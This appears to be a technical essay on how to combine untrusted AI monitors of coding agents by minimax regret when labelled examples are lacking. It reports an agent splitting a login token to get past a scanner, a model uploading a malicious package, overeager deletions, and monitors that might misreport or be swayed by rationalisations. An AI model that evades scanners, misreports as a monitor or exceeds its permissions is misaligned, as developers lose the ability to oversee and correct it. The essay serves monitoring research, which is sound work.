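# Combining several untrusted AI monitors by minimax regret when there is no validation set

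## What monitors report and what a validation set would supply

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. AI companies now give agents much of their internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. An agent with that much access can do harm, by mistake or otherwise, so developers use a second program, called a monitor, to watch it. The monitor reads the agent's actions and reports how likely they are to be misconduct, meaning any action the developer wants it to catch. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement inside large companies, where an AI model reviews transcripts of the agent's work after the fact and flags suspicious ones for human reviewers, who decide what to do about them. Other monitors check actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How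 we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and blocks those it classes as dangerous.

Most recorded misconduct is mundane. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both incidents to overeagerness.

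Any single monitor can fail on a given agent, so a developer may prefer to run several and combine their reports. If the developer has a validation set, meaning labelled examples of good and bad conduct that represent the agent being monitored, they can test each monitor on it and weight the monitors by how well they do. Without one, the developer needs a way to combine the reports without knowing which monitor to believe. One candidate from decision theory is minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall against the best available choice is smallest. How it compares with other rules depends on what the monitors report and what the validation set would have supplied.

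### Five scores for one action

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a script fails, and the agent posts the script to a public code-sharing site so someone else can look at it. The script may be harmless or confidential. Five monitors read the action, and each gives it a suspicion score, which is a probability that the action is misconduct. Monitors A and B report 0.02, C reports 0.03, D reports 0.05 and E reports 0.90.

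The mean of the five scores is 0.204 and their median is 0.03, so whether a human looks at the case may depend on which one is used. Four monitors may have missed a leak, or E may have raised a false alarm, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Disagreements on this scale do occur. For Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the company had 16 language models grade 2,904 recordings of coding agents for severity, from 1 to 10. In one recording the agent's job was to fix a bug and write tests, and it ran a full production pipeline that changed live data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave this a 2 and GPT-5.5 a 7, against a reference grade of 8. In another, the agent saved a website token to a configuration file, correctly noting that tokens of this type are public by design. Sonnet 4.6 again gave a 2 and GPT-5.5 again a 7, but here the reference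 grade was 2. The same two monitors produced the same split twice, and each came closer to the reference once. (The reference grades come from a more elaborate chain of AI models that knew which failure the researchers had planted. Apollo's staff agreed with it in 99 of 100 cases that they checked by hand.)

A severity grade of 7 out of 10 also does not mean a 70% chance of misconduct. To combine severity grades with suspicion scores, a developer must first convert the grades, which takes labelled examples.

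### How to measure a monitor

To turn scores into decisions, a developer needs a threshold. A monitor flags any action it scores at or above that threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, only E flags the posted script. At 0.05, D also flags it, and at 0.02, all five monitors do.

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. Its detection rate is the share of misconduct that it flags (the remainder is its miss rate), and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent actions that it flags. Measuring them requires a record of past actions already known to be misconduct or innocent. Suppose monitor E has a record of ten acts of misconduct and 1,000 innocent actions. E scored nine of the bad actions and 50 of the innocent ones at 0.90, and everything else at 0.01. At a threshold of 0.50, its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%.

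AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen act of misconduct receives a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent action, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. E has an AUROC of 0.925 on the invented record.

That figure makes E look better than it is, because misconduct is rare. Only nine of E's 59 alarms were real. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, therefore count only the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is below 20%, and rescale it so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and a guessing one scores 0.1. Their monitors look for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. In their tests, one model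 scored about 0.27 on this stricter measure when it answered only yes or no, 0.50 when they averaged five such answers, and 0.91 when it gave a single grade from 1 to 10, which is a good reason to ask monitors for graded scores.

A developer wants a monitor's scores to be calibrated as well as to rank actions correctly. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so about 90% of the actions it scores at 0.90 should turn out to be misconduct. For E the share is nine out of 59, or 15%, so a developer who had this record would read E's 0.90 as roughly 0.15. Monitor A might err in the other direction. Suppose A had given 0.02 to every bad action on the record and 0.01 to every innocent one. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but it would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.50, and its 0.02 for the posted script would be a strong sign of misconduct. Given these two records, both monitors'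 scores would be reasons to suspect the script, and A's would be the stronger evidence.

The mathematics of combining monitors uses the remaining measures, which come from information theory. Log loss is the penalty −ln(probability given to what turned out to be true). A confident score has a small log loss if it is right and a very large one if it is wrong. Entropy is the average log loss a score would have if it were the true probability. For a score p it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero at certainty and peaks at 0.69 for a score of 0.50.

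| Monitor | Score | Log loss if the action is misconduct | Log loss if it is innocent | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.03 | 3.51 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) is the extra log loss that one should expect from using a distribution q when p is true. For a yes-or-no matter such as misconduct it is

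D(p||q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the true probability that posting the script was misconduct is 0.90, a developer who relies on E has an expected log loss of 0.33, which is the entropy and the lowest possible value. A developer who relies on A has an expected log loss of 0.90 × 3.91 + 0.10 × 0.02, which is about 3.52. The difference, 3.20, is D(0.90||0.02). If the true probability is 0.02 and the developer relies on E, the extra loss is 2.16. The divergence is not symmetric, and in this example wrongly trusting A adds more loss than wrongly trusting E. Expected log loss is always lowest when the score equals the true probability, so shading a score does not help minimise it.

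### What labelled examples would settle

With a validation set, the developer can measure each monitor's reliability, such as E's detection rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 5% in the invented record, and see which errors the monitors share. If A, B, C and D all run on one underlying model, their four low scores may be little more informative than one. The developer can also recalibrate scores, as in reading E's 0.90 as 0.15, and choose a threshold by comparing what each candidate would have caught and what it would have wrongly flagged.

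Anthropic's gatekeeper shows how much the last choice matters in practice. It has a fast filter and a slower check that re-examines whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and would have stopped 8.5% of ordinary commands. With the slower check added, the system missed 17% of the dangerous actions but stopped only 0.4% of ordinary commands. Over 10,000 ordinary commands, that reduces interruptions from 850 to 40. Weighing this tradeoff requires examples of both dangerous actions and ordinary commands.

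### Why the examples are missing

Real misconduct is rare, and somebody has to notice it before anyone can label it. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions that the company gathered from sessions where an employee had refused a command or somebody flagged it afterwards. With nine misses in 52, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,010 test cases for monitors, names the lack of reliably labelled data as the main obstacle to measuring monitors. The labels that do exist tend to cover obvious cases. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees catch only the blatant cases.

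A developer also cannot treat a user's approval of a command as a label that the command is harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. In a test the company arranged, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it.

Old examples also go out of date, because a new agent can misbehave in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, to which the company gave staff limited access. Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. After a scanner blocked it for using a login token, it split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them again at run time, so that the whole token never passed through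 the scanner. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model until it had built new ones.

Training a monitor on labeled examples of one kind of misconduct can even make it worse at detecting another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate fell from 59% to zero on similar code, but rose to 86% on coding tasks where the agent exploits a loophole in the scoring.

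When developers lack real examples of misconduct, they use synthetic ones, which are transcripts in which a person or another model has staged the misconduct. These are informative only to the extent that they resemble real misconduct, which is hard to check. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the test examples were made. Staged misconduct also contains signs of the staging. A model instructed to complete a "side task" tends to write "side task" in its notes, and monitors often quote the phrase when they flag the misconduct, so the test overstates how good the monitors are.

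Real incidents can have features that nobody thought to stage. The same paper describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, uploaded a malicious package to a real public software library while its reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation. When Anthropic later ran its monitoring system over the record, the system flagged about 1% of the actions. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The gatekeeper missed 7% of a set of staged attacks, and Anthropic warns against taking this as the miss rate on real traffic.

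Synthetic examples can still help in choosing monitors. Storf and colleagues selected monitors using only synthetic transcripts, then tested them on 7,500 runs in which agents worked in real computing environments. Monitors that ranked high on the synthetic data generally ranked high on these runs too. The best scored 0.87 on partial AUROC, about as well as a monitor the researchers tuned on runs from the same environments. Further tuning on the synthetic data mostly brought no gain and sometimes made the monitors worse. However, the misconduct in the more realistic runs was also staged, because the agents had secret instructions to commit it. The results support using synthetic examples to discard poor monitors, but they are much weaker evidence for the exact error rates needed to set exact weights and thresholds.

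### No data, traffic only, a few labels

"No validation set" covers three situations that call for different methods.

A developer with no data has only the five scores and its own assumptions, so it can't do any of the four things a validation set is used for. Griffin and colleagues study this problem for an agent that has not yet been deployed. The harms in question have not happened, so there are no examples of them from that agent.

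More often the developer has traffic, an unlabelled log of the agent's ordinary work, presumably almost all of it innocent. The developer can use it to estimate false-alarm rates. If E has given 0.90 or more to one routine action in 20, its score for the posted script is unremarkable, but if it has done so only once in 10,000, the score deserves attention. Anthropic's 0.4% is such an estimate, based on 10,000 real commands by its own employees. A few undetected bad actions in a log of that size would hardly change the figure. But the developer can't use traffic to estimate how often a monitor misses misconduct, or to tell whether monitors that agree on innocent actions also miss the same bad ones.

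The third possibility is a handful of labels, like Anthropic's 52. With so few, you can spot a nearly useless monitor, but decent monitors are hard to tell apart. If one monitor missed nine of the 52 and another missed five, the difference could easily be luck.

### Weak monitors and dishonest ones

An untrusted monitor is one that may fail on some agents, either because it is weak or because it is dishonest. A weak monitor lacks the ability or the information to recognise the misconduct. For instance, Apollo Research found that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to flag violations. A dishonest monitor does not report its actual estimate. It might score the posted script at 0.02 even though its own analysis points to a leak.

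Weakness and dishonesty look identical on a single action, but a validation set helps more with weakness, which tends to be stable. A monitor that misses half of all leaks among the labelled examples will probably miss about half of similar leaks later, and the developer can discount its scores accordingly. Even a monitor that is reliably wrong is useful once the developer knows to reverse its scores. A dishonest monitor could score every labelled example correctly, gain weight from that record, and misreport only on the action that matters. The dishonest score could also be E's 0.90 rather than any of the four low ones, a false report that wastes the reviewers' time.

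An agent can also exploit weaknesses in a monitor that reports honestly. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its gatekeeper's input because a persuasive rationalisation could mislead the gatekeeper. When the company restored the explanations and command results, the gatekeeper performed worse on the real overeager actions.

### The best monitor changes with the task

Some recent comparisons suggest that no single monitor is best at everything, so a developer could not find the best one once and use it everywhere. *No One Monitor Fits All* tested five models under five monitoring strategies on two types of agent task, and no strategy was best in every case. GPT-5 needed only to read the agent's record directly. The older GPT-4o gained 0.31 in AUROC from "blind debate", in which other models argue over the case and the monitor sees only their arguments. The best strategy also varied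 with the type of task.

Yang and colleagues' results show the same instability across kinds of misconduct. Each score in the table is the sum of a monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate when it gave a yes-or-no verdict, so a perfect monitor scores 0 and one that flags at random scores 1.

| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
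| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Sycophancy and bias here means shifting an answer towards a misleading hint, and specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how the task defines or measures success. GPT-4o-mini is the worst of the four monitors on safety violations and the best on specification gaming. A developer with labelled examples only of safety violations would have thrown out the most useful monitor for specification gaming. Adding the miss and false-alarm rates treats both errors as equally bad, which few developers would accept. All four models are also old as of late 2026.

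Newer models seem to perform more consistently across types of failure. Apollo found that the two strongest monitors it tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, did well on all five types, from exposed passwords to unwanted deletions, though it still advises checking a monitor against the type of failure that matters most to the user. This reduces the problem for a developer who can afford such monitors and has grounds to trust them. But the researchers planted all of these failures in coding sessions, so the results give no evidence of how the monitors would perform on an agent that fails in a new way.

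## Three criteria: average loss, worst-case loss and worst-case regret

Monitors differ in which agents they catch, so a developer without a validation set has to decide how to use them before it knows what kind of agent it has. Decision theorists represent such a choice as a table, with a row for each action the developer can take, a column for each way the world might be, and an entry for the loss that action would then produce.

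Suppose the developer has two monitors, A and B, unrelated to the five above. It can rely on A, rely on B, or average their scores. The agent is one that A catches, one that B catches, or one that neither catches. The losses in the table are invented and combine the harm from missed misconduct with the time reviewers spend on false alarms.

| Option | Agent that A catches | Agent that B catches | Agent that neither catches |
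|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on A | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Rely on B | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Blend | 4 | 5 | 10 |

No option is best in every column, so the developer needs a criterion. L(a, s) is the loss from option a when the agent is of kind s.

To minimise average loss, the developer gives each kind of agent a probability π(s) and picks the option with the smallest Σ π(s) L(a, s). These probabilities are called a prior. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that A catches the agent and gives a 10% probability to B catching it. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 for relying on A, 4.1 for the blend and 7.4 for B, so the developer relies on A.

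The developer can minimise worst-case loss without any probabilities, by finding the largest loss in each row and picking the row where it is smallest. Here the largest loss is 10 in every row, so the criterion does not favour any of them. A small change could lead to a bad choice. If the blend's loss were 10.5 for an agent that neither monitor catches, because reviewers would have two sets of useless reports to read, the developer would have to reject the blend over that half point, however well it did in the other columns.

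Regret is the cost of an option minus the cost of the best option for the same kind of agent:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min over b of L(b, s).

Under minimax regret, the developer picks the option with the smallest figure in the last column of this table.

| Option | Agent that A catches | Agent that B catches | Agent that neither catches | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on A | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
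| Rely on B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Blend | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If a developer relies on one monitor, its loss can be as much as 7 higher than under the best choice. With the blend, the difference is at most 3, so a developer minimizing worst-case regret chooses the blend.

Blending two monitors' scores differs from tossing a coin to choose one monitor. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that if two options have largest regrets of M and N, the smallest worst-case regret a developer can reach by randomising between them is MN/(M + N). For A and B, this is 49/14, or 3.5. The blend does better because the loss from an averaged score can be smaller than the average of the two losses. For example, scores of 0.02 and 0.90 average to 0.46, which has a log loss of 0.78 if the action is misconduct and 0.62 if it is innocent. Tossing a coin to pick one of the two scores gives expected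 log losses of 2.01 and 1.16 respectively. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes the same effect in averages of climate models, and notes that it follows from algebra and so is not evidence that the models are good.

### Wald's rule and Savage's

The advice to minimise average loss, or equivalently maximise expected benefit, dates from the 1700s. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) defined the average-loss and worst-case-loss solutions for statistical problems in general. Wald thought the worst-case solution reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter", and he also needed it to prove theorems about which rules are worth considering.

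Leonard Savage put forward the version based on regret in 1951. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of a book from 1954, disclaims most of the credit. Wald had regarded as typical those problems where some option costs nothing in each state, and there regret and loss are the same number. (Savage calls regret "loss", because he found the word "regret" too emotional, which can confuse readers of the older literature.)

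Savage used a ladder to show why the difference between worst-case loss and worst-case regret matters. Its owner suspects that it is defective. A new ladder costs 1. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it is not. Someone who minimises worst-case loss throws the ladder away whatever a test shows, because the loss is then always 1. Suppose a free test is wrong 5% of the time. Acting on its result has an expected loss of 1.45 if the ladder is defective, so throwing the ladder away untested still has the smaller worst-case loss. But acting on the test has a worst-case regret of only 0.45, compared with 2 for throwing the ladder away untested. A developer who minimised worst-case loss could likewise ignore every audit of its monitors.

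### Losses that no option avoids

The last column of the regret table is all zeros because every option has a loss of 10 when neither monitor catches the agent. If those losses were all 1,000, the regrets and the choice would stay the same.

The larger losses would not change the ranking by average loss either, since they add the same amount to every row, but they would raise the averages. If the developer gives a 50% chance to the kind of agent that neither monitor catches, and divides the rest 90 to 10 as before, the average loss from relying on A rises from 1.8 to 5.9, or to 500.9 if the loss from such an agent is 1,000. A developer who looks at averages would notice the increase, but one who looks only at the largest regret would not, because the blend's largest regret would still be 3.

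A worst-case regret of 3 means that the blend's loss is at most 3 higher than that of the best option on the list, which may still be terrible. Minimax regret can help a developer decide how to weight its monitors, but whether to run the agent at all depends on the losses themselves, and the developer needs some other defence against agents that no monitor catches.

### The case for minimax regret

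The argument assumes that the developer can list the kinds of agent it might have but cannot defend any particular probabilities for them. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that Bayesians have long struggled to say where priors should come from. Some offer default priors, but they disagree on which one to use, and the choice affects the decision. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes the same complaint about medicine. Manski and two colleagues used minimax regret to compare climate policies across several credible climate models when they had no way to show which model was best. A developer with several monitors and a new agent is in much the same position. If the developer has run similar agents for a year, it is harder to believe that it cannot defend any probabilities.

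The argument also requires that nobody choose a dominated option, which most decision theorists accept. An option is dominated if another does at least as well for every kind of agent and better for at least one. A developer who follows minimax regret meets this requirement whenever the rule leaves a single option. If several options tie, the developer should discard any that are dominated.

Minimizing worst-case regret, unlike minimizing worst-case loss, assumes that a developer should judge a choice against what was achievable. No way of using A and B avoids the 10s in the last column, so they are no reason to prefer one way to another. If an option's largest regret is small, it is close to the best available for every kind of agent on the list.

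The remaining premise is that the largest shortfall matters more than the average one. Savage defends it by imagining an argument with a colleague who has a tip that another option is better. The person who follows minimax regret can reply that they will lose no more than a stated amount by their choice, and that the colleague cannot say the same. Savage found this persuasive only if the stated amount is quite small compared with what the alternatives risk. In the cost table it is 3 against 7, so the reply is somewhat persuasive, but less so than in the cases he had in mind. By 1971, when he wrote the preface to the second edition, he had lost faith in the approach and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

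Other theorists have derived minimax regret from axioms about consistent choice. Milnor (1951) began this work in *Games Against Nature*, and Stoye (2011) unified the later results in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), Stoye gives eight axioms, and anyone who accepts all of them must choose by minimax regret. Under one of them, ambiguity aversion, a mixture of two options that tie for best is also acceptable, which permits hedging between monitors. But the axioms mostly shift the disagreement from the rule to the axioms themselves. *Maximin Safety* (2015) changes one axiom and derives a different rule, which compares each option with the worst one available instead of the best, and finds that rule about as reasonable.

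### Adding an option can reverse the choice

Suppose the blend's loss is 10.5 for an agent that neither A nor B catches. Its largest regret is still 3, and the developer still picks it. Then a third monitor, C, becomes available, which catches exactly the agents that both A and B miss. The developer can rely on C alone but cannot yet combine it with the others.

| Option | Agent that A catches | Agent that B catches | Agent that neither catches | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
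|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Rely on B | 8 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Blend A and B | 4 | 5 | 10.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Rely on C | 10 | 10 | 2 | – | 9 |

With C on the list, the lowest achievable loss for an agent that A and B miss falls to 2, so the other three options now have large regrets in that column. The blend drops from first place to third, and A and B tie for first. C's availability has changed how the developer uses A and B, even though the developer does not use C. Average loss avoids this defect because each option's average depends only on its own row.

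The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. It rests on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice among the others. Savage agreed that the behaviour is absurd if the rule is supposed to find the best option, like telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken. But he replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best option, and that it is a rule of thumb for cases where people cannot say what is best. Manski replies that violating an axiom matters only if it makes somebody worse off, and the reversal does not lead anyone to make a dominated choice.

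Under Stoye's axioms, adding an option that is never strictly better than all the existing ones cannot make the developer switch from one existing option to another. So nobody can swing the result by adding a useless monitor as a decoy. C can change the choice because it is strictly best for one kind of agent. Adding C also gives the developer a reason to look at the last column again, since it makes an unavoidable loss avoidable. But that does not explain why half a point in that column should now outweigh a reduction of 4 in loss elsewhere.

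In practice, the reversal is a sign that the list of options is too short. If the developer finds a way to blend all three monitors, with losses of 5, 6 and 5, the blend's largest regret is 4, so the developer picks it. The developer should list every combination it could use before computing any regrets, and check whether its choice changes when it removes options it would never adopt.

### The worst case may be improbable

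A developer who is 90% sure that A catches the agent expects an average loss 2.3 higher with the blend than with A. Weaker confidence can also favor a single monitor. Let p be the chance that A catches the agent, given that exactly one of the two monitors does. The expected losses for such an agent are 9 − 8p for A, 2 + 6p for B and 5 − p for the blend. The blend has the lowest expected loss only when p is between 3/7 and 4/7, or about 43% and 57%, so a developer who is confident that p is outside that range expects to do better with a single monitor.

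Savage gave a starker example, a bet at even odds that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The largest possible regret is one stake whether a person takes the bet or declines it, so someone following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide. Yet in 1954 almost anyone would have thought it a sound investment to bet against obsolescence.

He also described an example from ordinary statistics, due to Herman Rubin, in which the task is to estimate a proportion from a sample, with squared error as the loss. The usual estimate is the sample proportion, and the minimax estimate shifts it slightly towards one half. In a sample of 100,000, the minimax estimate has the smaller expected loss only if the true proportion is within about 0.04 of one half, and even there the advantage is less than 1%. If the true proportion is 0.8, the usual estimate's expected loss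 is about a third smaller. A statistician would need to be fairly sure that the true proportion is within that narrow range to prefer the minimax estimate.

The usual reply is that people should use a probability if they have one. In his version of this reply, Savage admitted that he might attach a lower expected loss to the colleague's option and still not know his own mind well enough to act on it. Many developers are in a similar position, because they have some opinion about their monitors but would not rely heavily on the figure of 90%.

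### Between one prior and none

A developer with a vague opinion can compromise. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proposes choosing a weight λ between 0, which gives the minimax-regret rule, and 1, which gives the average-loss rule. The compromise gets at least a fraction λ of the average-loss rule's advantage in expected loss and adds at most the same fraction of its extra worst-case regret. With λ = 0.25, the developer could rely on A with probability 0.25 and use the blend otherwise. Under the 90–10 prior, this lowers expected loss from 4.1 to about 3.5, a quarter of the way to A's 1.8. It raises worst-case regret from 3 to 4, a quarter of the way to A's 7.

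Another intermediate criterion uses a set of priors instead of a single one. The developer writes down every prior it considers reasonable, calculates each option's expected regret under each prior, and picks the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. Statisticians call this robust Bayes or Gamma-minimax regret, after the letter Γ that stands for the set. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that it gives the average-loss choice when the set holds one prior and minimax regret when the set holds every possible prior.

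Suppose the developer assumes only that p, the chance that A is the monitor that catches the agent, is at least 60%, and assumes nothing about how likely an agent is to escape both. The largest expected regret is then 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 for A, 3 for the blend and 7 for B, so the developer relies on A. If the developer assumes only that p is at least 50%, A's largest expected regret rises to 3.5 and the blend becomes the better choice. A and the blend are tied when the lower bound on p is 4/7, so relying on A requires defending a bound of about 57%, which is much easier than defending 90%.

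Minimizing worst-case loss instead of worst-case regret fails here. Under one of the permitted priors, the agent is certain to escape both monitors, and every option has a loss of 10.

The set of priors can also represent firm knowledge of some quantities and ignorance of others. In an example from *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025), the priors in the set are identical for one quantity and unrestricted for a related one. A developer could similarly fix the false-alarm rates it has estimated from ordinary traffic and let the miss rates vary. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) refines the method by giving each prior a weight, so that a far-fetched prior counts for less.

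A rule that the developer fixes before seeing any evidence can look wrong afterwards, even if it was well chosen. Lim and Park applied minimax regret to an experiment in Saudi Arabia. Researchers told some men how many other men support women working outside the home, a number that most had underestimated, and then offered to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, seven of the 30 men who had received the information signed up, against one of the 16 who had not. A conventional one-sided test counts this as significant evidence that the information helps (p = 0.041). Yet the minimax-regret rule is to withhold the information, because the six extra sign-ups are fewer than seven, which is half of the 14 extra participants. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups with such conflicts, though 16 of them used a looser standard of significance. They recommend first using the data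 to narrow the list of possible states, and then minimising the largest regret over those that remain. A developer who obtains a few labels could narrow its list of agents in the same way.

### The result depends on which agents are on the list

If the developer removes the agents that only B catches, A has no regret for any remaining agent, so the developer relies on A. If the developer instead adds a high-stakes version of the agents that A catches, with losses ten times as large (10 for A, 80 for B and 40 for the blend), the largest regrets become 7, 70 and 30, and the developer still relies on A. If the developer also adds a high-stakes version of the agents that B catches, the choice returns to the blend. One entry with very large losses can therefore determine the choice, however unlikely that agent is.

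Average loss depends on the list too if the developer has no real prior and gives every entry the same probability. With one entry for agents that A catches and one for agents that B catches, the average losses are 5 for A, 5 for B and 4.5 for the blend. If the developer splits the first entry into three by the type of file the agent tampers with, each with the same losses as before, the averages become 3, 6.5 and 4.25, and A replaces the blend as the best choice. The largest regrets stay the same, because duplicating an entry does not change a maximum.

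Savage applied minimax regret to a committee whose members hold different opinions, with one column for each member. He called the result "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or ten do. For a panel of monitors, this is an advantage if those that agree share an underlying model, but it discards good evidence if they reached the same score independently. Savage also warned that members might misstate their opinions to sway the decision, and an untrusted monitor might do the same.

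Manski accepts that the list is a matter of judgment, but asks that it rest on plausible theory and the available data. He calls it a list of "known unknowns" and says decision theory does not attempt to deal with possibilities nobody has thought of. For a developer, the blend's guarantee of 3 therefore covers only agents that resemble one of the columns. Nobody would have included a column for the OpenAI model that disguised a login token until somebody had seen that behavior.

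## The capacity-achieving prior

To apply minimax regret to suspicion scores, a developer needs a list of possibilities and a loss for each. The simplest list has one possibility per monitor, and in possibility k, monitor k's score is the true probability that the action is misconduct. With log loss, the scores determine every loss, so the developer doesn't have to invent any.

Let p_k be the distribution that monitor k reports, with its score on misconduct and the remainder on innocence, and let q be the distribution that the developer reports after combining the monitors. If monitor k is right, the regret of reporting q is the KL divergence D(p_k||q), so the minimax-regret report is the q that solves

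min over q of max over k of D(p_k||q).

Of the five monitors that scored the posted script, A gave it 0.02 and E gave it 0.90. Relying on A alone risks a regret of 3.20, and relying on E alone risks 2.16. The minimax answer for these two is to report 0.436, a mixture with a weight of 0.527 on A and 0.473 on E, which has a regret of 0.48 whichever of them is right. Information theorists call these weights the capacity-achieving prior because, by the redundancy–capacity theorem, they also solve a problem about sending messages over a noisy line.

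### The theorem and its proof

Suppose someone picks a monitor at random, choosing monitor k with probability w_k, and then draws a verdict from that monitor's distribution. With E, the verdict is "misconduct" 90% of the time and "innocent" 10% of the time. Across all the monitors, the verdicts follow the mixture q_w = Σ w_k p_k. The mutual information between monitor and verdict is the average divergence of the monitors from their mixture:

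I(w) = Σ w_k D(p_k||q_w).

It measures how much the verdict reveals, on average, about which monitor issued it. For a finite number of monitors, the theorem is

min over q of max over k of D(p_k||q) = max over w of I(w).

The proof has three steps. I assume nothing about the scores except that they are strictly between 0 and 1.

For a fixed q, the largest regret over single monitors equals the largest weighted average of the regrets, Σ w_k D(p_k||q), over all weights w. An average cannot exceed its largest term, and putting all the weight on the monitor with the largest regret makes the two equal. The problem is therefore a game in which the developer picks q to make the average small and an opponent picks w to make it large.

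The second step swaps the order of the two choices, so that the opponent picks w first and the developer responds. The swap cannot raise the value, because responding is never a disadvantage. By the minimax theorem, it does not lower the value either if both players choose from convex sets, at least one of which is closed and bounded, and the payoff is suitably continuous, concave in the opponent's choice and convex in the developer's. These conditions hold here because the average is linear in w and KL divergence is convex in q. *Minimax Filtering Regret via Relations Between Information and Estimation* (No and Weissman, 2013) checks the same conditions for a harder problem, in which the observer tracks a signal through continuous noise. Without the first step, the opponent would have to name a single monitor and the developer could copy it with no regret, so the swapped value for A and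 E would be zero instead of 0.48.

It remains to find the developer's best response to given weights. Since ln(p_k/q) = ln(p_k/q_w) + ln(q_w/q), averaging over verdicts and monitors gives

Σ w_k D(p_k||q) = I(w) + D(q_w||q).

The last term is never negative and is zero only if q = q_w, so the best response is the mixture q_w. Its average regret is I(w), and the opponent picks the weights that maximize I(w). Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, go through the same three steps for a learner that makes a series of predictions.

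### Equal regrets

A second proof does without the minimax theorem and also gives a way to recognise the right weights. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2025), in *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction*, use it for a more general version. Let w\* be the weights with the largest mutual information, q\* their mixture and I\* that largest value. Now move a small share t of the total weight to some monitor j, which changes the mixture to q_t. By the identity above, the mutual information becomes

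(1 − t) I\* + t D(p_j||q\*) − D(q_t||q\*).

The last term shrinks with the square of t, so it is negligible for small t. If monitor j's regret were above I\*, the move would raise the mutual information above its maximum, I\*, which is impossible. So no monitor has a regret above I\*. Since the average regret under w\* is I\*, every monitor with positive weight must have a regret of exactly I\*.

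Conversely, if all monitors with positive weight have the same regret and no other monitor has more, then the report q\* produced by those weights is minimax. By the identity, any other report q has an average regret higher by D(q\*||q), so its largest regret is also higher. The minimax report is therefore unique, although several sets of weights may produce it.

With all five monitors, the answer is still 0.436:

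| Monitor | Score | Regret of reporting 0.436 if this monitor is right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.480 | 0.527, shared with B |
| B | 0.02 | 0.480 | 0.527, shared with A |
| C | 0.03 | 0.445 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.387 | 0 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.480 | 0.473 |

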